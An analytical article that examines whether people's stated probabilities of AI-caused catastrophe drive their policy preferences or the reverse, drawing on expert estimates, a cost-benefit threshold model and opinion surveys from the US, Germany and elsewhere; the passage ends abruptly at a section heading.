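# Do Stated Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Follow from Policy Preferences?

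## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is, and what the claim says about it

P(doom) is an informal name for one person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give such numbers usually have one of two dangers in mind, which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes as humans turning very powerful AI into a weapon and humans losing control of it. The term began as shorthand among rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in probability and AI. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and some of the field's founders began to warn about AI.

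People who give a high p(doom) tend to want restrictions on AI, such as a pause in development, licences for the largest models or an international treaty, while people who give a low one tend to want few or no new rules. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts, though Field measured their agreement with various statements, not their probabilities. Experts who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think the catastrophic risks were overstated, and they wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists to arrive sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent gave more weight to precaution.

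A correlation between stated probabilities of catastrophe and policy preferences does not show which causes the other. The risk-first claim is that people estimate the risk and derive their policy preferences partly from that estimate. The policy-first claim is that policy preferences produce the stated probabilities more than the reverse. A common cause, such as distrust of technology companies, could also shape both without either producing the other.

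### The numbers, and what they are numbers of

Published figures cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists these:

| Person | Position | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | computer scientist working on AI safety | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% |
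| Dan Hendrycks | director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, formerly at OpenAI | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner | 20% |
| Elon Musk | founder of the AI company xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner | 10–20% |
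| Vitalik Buterin | co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun | Turing Award winner, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about ten thousand. The decimals matter less, because Field gives 99% for Yampolskiy and effectively zero for LeCun, while Scribner gives 99.99% for Yampolskiy.

These probabilities also cover different outcomes. Christiano's figure covers any way in which humanity irreversibly wrecks its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and Christiano put extinction at only about 20%. Amodei's range is for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes many outcomes short of extinction. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment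 of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 respondents to that question. A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers.

Another definition is based on the number of deaths. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, helped set up a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these systems put the probability of AI causing roughly a billion deaths at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

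Some of these events contain others, and it helps to check which before calling two people opponents. Extinction involves the death of 10% of humanity, so nobody can coherently think extinction the likelier of the two. Permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a person may give it 20% and mass death 2% without contradiction. Other pairs of numbers do conflict. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade, as Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports. Hubinger's number is higher than the AI systems' figure for 2050, although his event is the more extreme and his deadline the earlier. No choice of definition makes those two estimates agree. (Wording has effects of its own on the answers, even where the event stays fixed.)

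### Three things that are easy to run together

A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely an AI catastrophe is. It may differ from the person's credence, which is how likely they actually think a catastrophe is. A policy preference is what the person wants done about AI.

Hinton's case shows that a stated probability can be only loosely tied to a credence, even when nobody suspects bad faith. In 2024 Hinton gave two numbers: above 50% on his own reading of the arguments, and 10–20% once he had allowed for the opinions of people who disagreed. Both are sincere, and a journalist could accurately quote either. Scribner reports that Hinton has since told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess and offering a "gut feeling". If a credence is that weakly grounded, a speaker's wishes or audience could influence the number without the speaker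 noticing.

A speaker can also shift the stated probability on purpose. Harford notes that people make forecasts to get attention, build a reputation or influence others, and retells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI. The king planned to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. This gave the king a reason to keep him alive but no information about either man's health. Hubinger seems to have had such suspicions in mind when he wrote that Anthropic's staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. That is a claim about their credence, which an outsider cannot check directly.

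### The charge in both directions

LeCun makes the accusation against high numbers. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many people who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", specifying that he meant effective altruism, a philosophical and philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey and regretted it, makes a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thinks vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" that hides harms AI is already doing. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most researchers regard the risk as a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

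Commentators have attributed other motives to AI companies. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) lists three: to advertise a product by calling it dangerous, to distract from present harms, and to bring about rules that only a few large firms could satisfy. The advertising theory is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own view, since he calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

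Critics who say that low estimates are biased by motive usually point to money. Alexander observes that Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the danger, and adds in parentheses that the third winner "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". Alexander leaves readers to infer the general argument, which is that people who profit from AI, or who dislike regulation for other reasons, have a motive to believe or say that there is little to regulate.

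Alexander's defence of the high numbers rests mainly on two facts. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Amodei was already discussing the destruction of humanity by superintelligent AI in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. The case of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the dispute in which Hubinger spoke, also supports this defence. According to Constantin, Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested and said that he had nothing more to gain from a high valuation.

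This is good evidence against a financial motive. It is much weaker evidence against the policy-first claim, because an academic without shares can still have a policy view. Amodei told a podcast in 2017 that he hoped competing organisations could be brought to cooperate on safety, so he has long held both his estimate and his policy view, and the dates don't show which came first. The same test removes part of the suspicion about LeCun, because he gave his figure of under 0.01% by 2024, before he founded his present company, AMI Labs. But he was working for Meta at the time, which also had a stake in AI.

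Arguments from interest are also weak because either side can use them against the other. A safety researcher's standing depends on the risk being large, while a developer's profits depend on its seeming small, so anyone who dislikes a stated probability can find an interest behind it. Going further requires knowing how a person's probability and policy preferences would be linked if they were reasoning honestly.

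### How an estimate should bear on a policy

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure that costs C would remove a fraction r of the risk. Without the measure the expected loss is pL, and with it the expected loss is p(1 − r)L. The difference, prL, is the expected benefit, so the measure is worth its cost when prL exceeds C, or

p > C / (rL).

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L = 100, and a measure costing C = 0.1 would remove a fifth of the risk (r = 0.2). The threshold is 0.1 / (0.2 × 100) = 0.005, or 0.5%. For a person whose p is 1%, the expected benefit is 0.2, twice the cost. For a person at 25%, it is 5, fifty times the cost. Both should support the measure. A poll of the two would find no connection between their estimates and their votes, but it would be wrong to conclude that the estimates played no role. The difference between their estimates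 would matter if the measure cost 2 instead of 0.1, because the threshold would then be 10% and only the second person should support it. LeCun's estimate is low enough to justify rejecting the measure even at a cost of 0.1.

People can also share an estimate and disagree about the policy. Someone at 5% who thinks the measure would remove a hundredth of the risk, where others expect a fifth, has a threshold of 10% and should oppose it. Someone who believes a pause in one country would give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere has a negative r, so a higher p makes the pause worse in that person's view. A high estimate together with opposition to regulation is therefore no sign of bad faith or confusion, and neither is a fairly low estimate together with support for it.

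In practice, people often make the argument without stating p. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, which is the product of p and r. To believe in such a reduction, someone who puts the risk at 1% must think mathematicians can remove a tenth of it, while someone who puts it at 25% need only think they can remove 1/250 of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) approaches the threshold from the other side, asking how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. The growth lost to a restriction belongs in C, and for a long moratorium it could be by far the largest part.

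The formula simplifies by treating a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same expected size, and by assuming that somebody can supply p. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that policymakers rely on experts' best guesses where there is little data or detailed theory, and proposes a different way of expressing the uncertainty. The objection matters little for cheap measures, because a person who can say only that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 25% already knows that it exceeds 0.5%. It is more serious for expensive measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to the race towards AI that surpasses humans. Its case relies on Bengio's 20%, Amodei's 10–25%, and the 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey who saw at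 least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A halt would cost so much that it matters a great deal whether the right figure is 20% or 2%.

### Five explanations of the correlation

The treaty proposal argues from risk to remedy, as nearly all such documents do. The order of the premises on the page is no guide to the order in which the writers came to believe them. At least five explanations would produce the same correlation between estimates and policy views:

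- Risk-first: people judge how likely a catastrophe is and choose policies partly on the strength of that judgement. It would count in favour of this if new information about the technology, with no mention of policy, moved people's estimates across a measure's threshold and their support for the measure then followed.
- Motivated reasoning: people weigh the evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, and they believe the number that comes out. One would expect supporters and opponents of regulation to apply stricter standards to whichever evidence is unwelcome, and to keep to their numbers when accuracy pays.
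- Solution aversion: people deny or shrink a problem because they dislike the remedy attached to it. An experimenter could give everyone the same account of the danger, attach a ban for some and a more agreeable remedy for others, and see whether opponents of bans report a lower risk when the ban comes with it.
- Common cause: a third factor, such as distrust of technology companies or acquaintance with the literature on AI safety, shapes both the estimate and the policy preference. The correlation should then fade among people who are alike in that factor, and an intervention that moved only the estimate should leave the policy preference where it was.
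- Insincere report: the stated probability differs from the credence, either because the answer signals loyalty or feeling (expressive responding) or because the speaker wants to influence what others do (strategic misreporting). Here the number should change with the audience, or with a reward for accuracy, while the evidence stays the same.

The policy-first claim could be true of what people believe, through motivated reasoning or solution aversion, or only of what they say, through strategic misreporting. A critic who accuses somebody of inflating a number should say which they mean, since the first is a charge of bias and the second a charge of dishonesty.

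Accurate forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to reward. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives people the highest expected payment when they report their true credence. But a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction would not be alive to be paid. Researchers can instead use reciprocal scoring, which pays people to predict the forecasts of another accurate group. That group could be superforecasters, people with a verified record of very accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

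A person may fit several of the explanations at once, or fit one imperfectly. Gowers admits that he long resisted thinking about extinction risk because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a large effort to reduce it. This resembles solution aversion, except that the unwelcome remedy was work for Gowers himself, not regulation. The aversion also affected his beliefs only through what he read. Gowers has no evident financial stake, so someone who looked only for shares and salaries would miss this pressure towards low probabilities.

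### Preferring a policy and expecting it

A policy preference is no evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen. A forecast of which policies governments will adopt is evidence, and a careful forecaster has to take it into account. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they adopt strict controls. These are conditional forecasts, probabilities given on the assumption that some other event or policy occurs. Write q for the chance that governments adopt the controls. The overall probability is then

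p = q × 5% + (1 − q) × 20%.

Someone who thinks the controls are very likely to be adopted (q = 0.8) should report 8%, while someone who gives them a chance of 0.1 should report 18.5%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about politics, even though they agree about the technology and what the controls would achieve, and may want the controls equally.

Actual respondents reason this way. The founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai gave a figure below 1% in September 2026, reasoning that humanity would always find ways to intervene. Some questions are meant to exclude this expectation by fixing the policy in advance. Scribner reproduces a chart of experts' estimates for several kinds of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, all assuming that companies continue on their current path. The highest estimate is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. At a public event at Harvard, the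 organisers adapted the 2023 survey question and added a parenthesis about AI development going on "unimpeded". The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The parenthesis may account for some of the gap, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists the self-selected audience, the answer format and more than two years of progress in AI among the likely reasons.

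The distinction also matters for the threshold formula, where p is the risk without the measure, 20% in the example. Someone who uses 8% because the controls will probably pass anyway has counted the controls' benefit before deciding whether to support them, and will underestimate that benefit by more than half. An advocate of controls who comes to think the campaign is failing, meanwhile, has an honest reason to raise their overall p(doom). The increase will look to an opponent like exaggeration for political effect, and the only way to tell whether it is would be to check the two conditional forecasts.

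## Surveys that measure estimated risk and policy views together

The simplest argument for the policy-first claim starts from the correlation between how dangerous people think AI is and what they want done about it. Written out, it runs:

1. People who see more danger in AI also want more restrictions on it.
2. The correlation is too strong to have come from people inferring their policy views from the risk, because the risk is only one of the things that bear on a policy.
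3. So the policy views must come first and shape the estimates.

Researchers have tested the first premise by asking the same people about risk and policy. It holds in most of their surveys, but the strength of the correlation depends heavily on the policy question.

### How closely perceived risk and policy views go together

The strongest correlation comes from the United States. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,099 adults' answers to the mid-2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They built a risk score from agreement, on a seven-point scale, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the USA, and future generations. Three other answers measured support for slowing AI development, and another three measured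 support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. The risk score correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and at 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Bullock and colleagues then compared people who were alike in age, gender, race, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. Among such people, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. Trust and demographics together explained 28% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

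However, the risk score measures agreement with statements about harm rather than the probability respondents assign to catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.01% should both disagree that AI is "likely" to cause it, despite their very different estimates. Respondents' agreement averaged 3.86 for the extinction statement, just under the midpoint of 4, and 5.07 for harm to future generations, so a high score mostly reflects a belief that AI will do some kind of harm.

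A much larger survey found a weaker relationship. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support for regulation was 0.63 points higher among those on the risk side of the scale than among those on the opportunity side, after adjustment for country, demographics, ideology, knowledge and trust. That difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the gap between people with high and low education. People who chose the midpoint of the risk scale supported regulation slightly less than those on the opportunity side, so support did not rise steadily with perceived risk.

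Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between proposals whose features varied at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for governing AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. They chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when its purpose was people's safety than when it was innovation, and the difference was larger among those who saw AI as risky. Respondents' views of the risk were not randomized, so the link between those views and the preference for safety is correlational, like the other evidence here.

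In Germany, the relationship between beliefs about AI risk and policy views almost disappears for one policy question and is strong for another. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) fitted a Bayesian network to a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. A Bayesian network is a statistical model drawn as a graph, in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the first helps to predict the second. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, which left little variation for any belief to explain. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for only 0.4% of the variance in the model's output on that question, and seeing AI as a risk or an opportunity accounted for none.

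The other question was whether the European Union's AI regulation was strict enough. Among Germans who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% said it was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Only 23% of the sample had heard of the regulation, so many respondents were judging rules they knew almost nothing about and had little basis for an answer other than their feelings about AI.

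These differences make sense if people mean different things by "regulation". Someone may want rules on privacy or labelling while thinking AI threatens nobody's life. Support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI has the strongest correlation with estimated risk, and such a ban is hard to want for any reason except danger.

Among experts, policy preferences correlate mostly with beliefs about how AI will behave. Field asked the AI experts in his survey when the world should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and about 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Average agreement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly was 3.4 out of 5 among those who answered "soon" and 1.8 among those who answered "never".

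An expert looking for an excuse to push ahead could also have agreed with Field's statement that such AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Agreement with it had almost no correlation with preferred timing (0.09). This is mild evidence that the experts weren't simply endorsing whatever suited their policy preferences. However, about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and a sample this small could miss a modest correlation. Experts who want such AI soon may also not like to think that it is far away.

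### How strong a correlation honest inference would produce

According to the second premise, correlations like these are too strong to result from people basing their policy views on their risk estimates. Checking this requires knowing how strong a correlation such reasoning would produce. A measure is worth its cost C if the probability of catastrophe p exceeds the threshold T = C/(rL), where r is the fraction of the risk the measure removes and L is the loss from a catastrophe. People disagree about C, r and L, so their thresholds differ.

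Suppose people support a measure more strongly the further their p lies above their T, counting in ratios, so that the strength of support is log p − log T. Write σp for the standard deviation of log p across the population and σT for that of log T, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The correlation between estimates and support is then

σp / √(σp² + σT²).

If people differ as much about thresholds as about the risk, the correlation between risk estimates and policy views is 0.71. If thresholds vary a third more widely than estimates, it is 0.60, the AIMS figure. If everyone shares the same threshold, it is 1. People who derive their policy views from the risk can therefore show any positive correlation up to 1, so the second premise is false as stated. Published estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of ten thousand, so σp, the spread of risk estimates, could easily be the larger term.

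None of this shows that the AIMS respondents reasoned from risk to policy, since reasoning from policy to risk could also produce 0.60. A connection between p and T would be more telling. People who start from wanting a ban have a motive to believe that the danger is great, that governments can enforce the ban and that it will cost little, while people who start from the risk have no particular reason to hold these beliefs together.

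The AIMS data allow a partial check for backward reasoning. Bullock and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a combined measure of trust in governments and belief in their power to regulate AI were more supportive of slowdowns and bans, with other factors held constant. People who perceived more risk scored slightly lower on this measure (a correlation of −0.12), whereas backward reasoning would have produced a positive correlation. A general distrust of institutions could have hidden some backward reasoning, because a person who distrusts everybody will expect companies to cause harm and governments to fail to stop it.

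### Concern and probability

Most polls about AI do not ask for anything close to a probability. The longest American series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives 37% for 2021, 38% for 2022, and 52% for both 2023 and June 2026. People can give this answer because of their jobs, their privacy or their children's homework. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71% of respondents to Pew's February 2026 poll expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

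Even when a question uses the word "risk", people do not seem to think of extinction. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly half (48.6%) chose one of the top two of five answers when asked how risky AI would be for society, but only 24.1% did when asked how risky it would be for themselves. If respondents had been thinking of extinction, the two figures should have been much closer, because extinction would kill them too. The gap suggests that they were thinking of harms that fall mostly on others.

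A question about risk or concern also combines how likely a harm is (p in the threshold formula) with how bad it would be (L). Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked 400 registered US voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate 18 possible harms for likelihood and impact. The voters gave higher ratings on both, but the difference between the groups was about twice as large for impact. Both groups thought existential harms, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging.

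The voters also wanted slower development than the experts did. This fits the risk-first claim, but the two groups differ in many other ways, including that the experts work on AI for a living. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. Only 120 of the 8,000 experts they emailed took part, so the answers may not be typical of experts in general.

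Surveys of the public therefore test whether policy preferences shape a general sense that AI is dangerous, which is only indirect evidence about what shapes p(doom) estimates. If policy preferences have little influence on a vague sense of danger, which few facts constrain, it would be a little surprising if they dominated a considered estimate. But the people who publish such estimates, unlike most poll respondents, are deeply involved in AI policy.

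### What party politics adds

Comparing political parties can test whether policy preferences drive risk estimates without relying on the size of a correlation. In the United States, Democrats generally favor regulating business more than Republicans do. If favoring regulation in general made people see AI as dangerous, Democrats should have been more worried about AI than Republicans from the start.

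*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but that the two parties were level by 2025. The parties still disagreed about regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, described in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, far more Democrats than Republicans thought that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The table lists these results with others on perceived risk and trust.

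| Answer | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% | Anderson and Bishop |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI highly risky for society | October 2025 | 47% | 49% | Eom and colleagues |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | early 2026 | 53% | 77% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
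| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | February 2026 | 61% | 74% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | February 2026 | 53% | 65% | Gottfried and colleagues |

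Democrats are 24 points more likely than Republicans to say there is too little regulation (77% to 53%), but only two points more likely to call AI highly risky (49% to 47%). A rough calculation shows why this is a problem for the policy-first claim. The 24-point gap corresponds to about two-thirds of a standard deviation in how much regulation people want. If policy views affected perceived risk strongly enough to account for the whole AIMS correlation of 0.60, Democrats should be about 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.4 standard deviations higher in perceived risk. Given the Republicans' 47%, about 63% of Democrats would then call AI highly risky, but only 49% do.

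The calculation combines different surveys, years and questions, so it can only indicate a rough size. It also assumes that nothing else raises the Republican figure. In *Conservatism Predicts Aversion to Consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) found across five studies that more conservative people trusted AI less and were less comfortable with it, largely because they saw it as riskier. This tendency could be raising Republicans' estimates and offsetting an effect of policy views that lowers them.

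Answers to the Annenberg question probably reflect party loyalty as well as policy preferences, so the real difference in preferences may be smaller than the 24-point gap. Saying that "the government" has done too little criticises whoever is in power, and Republicans had a reason to avoid criticising a Republican president. Pew's figures on confidence in the government show the same pattern more clearly. Republicans were the less trusting party in 2024, under a Democratic president, and Democrats were in 2026, under a Republican one.

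Party loyalty seems to have affected concern about AI as well. From 2023 to 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by nine points while the Democratic share rose by five, although both groups were seeing the same technology. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American approach by the end of 2025 as putting innovation and market-led governance first, so Republicans who took their lead from the White House would have heard that AI was an opportunity. These opposite shifts are the best evidence in the party polls that politics can influence how dangerous AI seems.

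The political effect is smaller than the effect of the technology itself. Concern across the whole population rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and there was no comparable political change that year. Overall concern has hardly changed since, because the two parties' shifts largely offset each other.

The German data resemble the American ones. Among voters of left-wing parties, 94% wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 88% among voters of right-wing parties. But voting intention explained none of the variance in the model's output on fear of uncontrollable AI. Cremaschi and colleagues' network allowed voting intention to influence beliefs about AI but not the reverse, so it could not test whether such fears change votes. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, left-right ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor the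 preference for safety over innovation.

Where ideology matters, it may work through perceived risk. In the AIMS survey, conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans, with a coefficient of 0.11. The coefficient was 0.10 after controlling for trust, but fell to 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, after controlling for perceived risk. This is consistent with conservatism making people see more risk and that risk making them want a ban, as Castelo and Ward's results suggest.

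All this counts against the idea that fear of AI simply reflects ordinary party politics. It is much weaker evidence about preferences specific to the AI debate, such as an effective altruist's wish for a pause or a technology investor's wish for speed, because these do not follow party lines. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of respondents who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said that the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Party cannot explain much of that 40-point difference if supporters of different parties barely differ in how risky they think AI is.

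### A third factor behind both

The third premise of the argument from correlation allows only two explanations: people infer their policy views from their risk estimates, or their policy preferences shape those estimates. It leaves out common causes, which can also produce a correlation, as an invented population of 1,000 people shows.

Half of the 1,000 respondents distrust AI companies. Of these 500, 60% rate the risk as high and 80% want regulation. Of the other 500, 20% rate the risk as high and 40% want regulation. Within each group, people who rate the risk as low are just as likely to want regulation as people who rate it as high.

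| | Rate risk high | Of these, want regulation | Rate risk low | Of these, want regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI companies | 300 | 240 | 200 | 160 |
| Do not distrust them | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone | 400 | 280 (70%) | 600 | 320 (53%) |

A pollster who asked only about risk and regulation would find that 70% of people who rate the risk as high support regulation, compared with 53% of the rest. If the pollster also asked about trust in AI companies, the difference would disappear both among people who trust the companies and among people who don't. Fear of AI would therefore not be causing support for regulation, or the reverse. A campaign that convinced everyone that the risk was high would leave overall support for regulation unchanged at 60%, unless it also changed how people felt about the companies.

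If a common cause accounts for the whole relationship between risk estimates and policy views, their correlation equals the product of the cause's correlations with each. In this example, distrust correlates at 0.41 with both rating the risk as high and wanting regulation, so distrust alone would produce a correlation of 0.17 between them.

Those strengths are realistic. In the AIMS survey, trust in AI companies had a correlation of −0.39 with perceived risk and −0.41 with support for a slowdown. The product of these is 0.16, about a quarter of the 0.60 correlation that Bullock and colleagues observed. Correcting for the imprecision of their trust score raises the product only to about 0.21. Trust in AI technologies gives a slightly larger product than trust in AI companies, at 0.20. A single factor that explained the full 0.60 would need a correlation of about 0.77 with both perceived risk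 and policy views, and no kind of trust that Bullock and colleagues measured comes near that.

Some of the remainder may come from the wording of the questionnaire. All four AIMS statements about risk describe AI as dangerous, and five of the six statements about policy favour restriction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this kind of problem and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variance in all their main measures, below the customary warning level of 50%. They describe the check as suggestive, not definitive.

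#### A general feeling about AI

A simple like or dislike of AI could account for much more. Psychologists call using such feelings to judge risks the affect heuristic. People who feel good about a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who feel bad about it do the opposite. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, found that this inverse relationship became stronger when people had to judge quickly. They also gave some participants information only about a technology's benefits. Those who read that the benefits were large then rated the risks as lower.

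The German survey shows a pattern of this kind. Of respondents who strongly disagreed that AI will make everyday life easier, 64% strongly agreed that they feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed that it would make life easier. How convenient AI is tells us little about whether people can control it, since a more capable system could well be both more convenient and harder to control. The simplest explanation is that many people answered both questions from one overall feeling about AI. But some may have reasonably inferred that an AI beyond human control would not make anyone's life easier.

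If a feeling of this sort lies behind the answers, the question of whether the estimate or the policy view came first has no useful answer for these people, since both express the same attitude. Statistical adjustment is also difficult, because controlling for the feeling might remove a common cause or might remove the perceived risk itself, since people who conclude that AI is dangerous usually come to dislike it.

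#### Worldviews and familiarity

A second family of explanations starts from people's values. According to the theory of cultural cognition, developed by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others, people differ in whether they prefer a hierarchical or an egalitarian society, and in whether they think individuals or the community should be responsible for people's welfare. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, explain that people who favour hierarchy and individualism tend to be sceptical of environmental risks, because acknowledging them would justify restricting commerce and industry. Egalitarians who favour the community tend to believe in such risks readily, because they already distrust commerce and industry.

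This theory is often offered as a common-cause account, since the worldview comes before both the estimate and the policy view. But the reason it gives for the individualist's low estimate is that a high one would support restrictions. That is a policy preference at work, only a more general one than a view about AI. Someone who accepts the cultural explanation has therefore accepted part of the policy-first claim. (Experiments on how people read evidence can test this mechanism much more directly than surveys can.)

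O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?*, studied how these values relate to attitudes to AI, using surveys of US adults and of technology workers studying for a computer science degree. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology all helped to explain attitudes to AI. Expected benefits influenced whether people wanted AI used but not how they wanted it governed. Aversion to risk and scepticism about technology are not policy preferences. A generally cautious person will tend to give a high estimate of the danger and to want precautions, without having adjusted either to suit the other.

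The cultural theory fits the history of American opinion less well. Conservatives' dislike of restrictions on business should have made them the less worried group, but for several years they were more worried. Either the theory's dimensions differ too much from party and ideology for the comparison to work, or AI had not yet acquired the political meaning that climate change has. The second possibility would help explain why Republican concern fell after a Republican administration championed AI development.

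For experts, familiarity with the AI safety literature is a more specific candidate. Field asked respondents how well they knew terms from it, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew this term better agreed less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The difference was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

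Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who were already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, so familiarity could be a result of the estimate. If reading the arguments does raise people's estimates, that mostly supports the risk-first claim, since the arguments are about the technology. Reading would be a separate common cause of estimates and policy views only if it also passed on a preference for particular policies, as a community's literature easily can.

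#### The nuclear precedent

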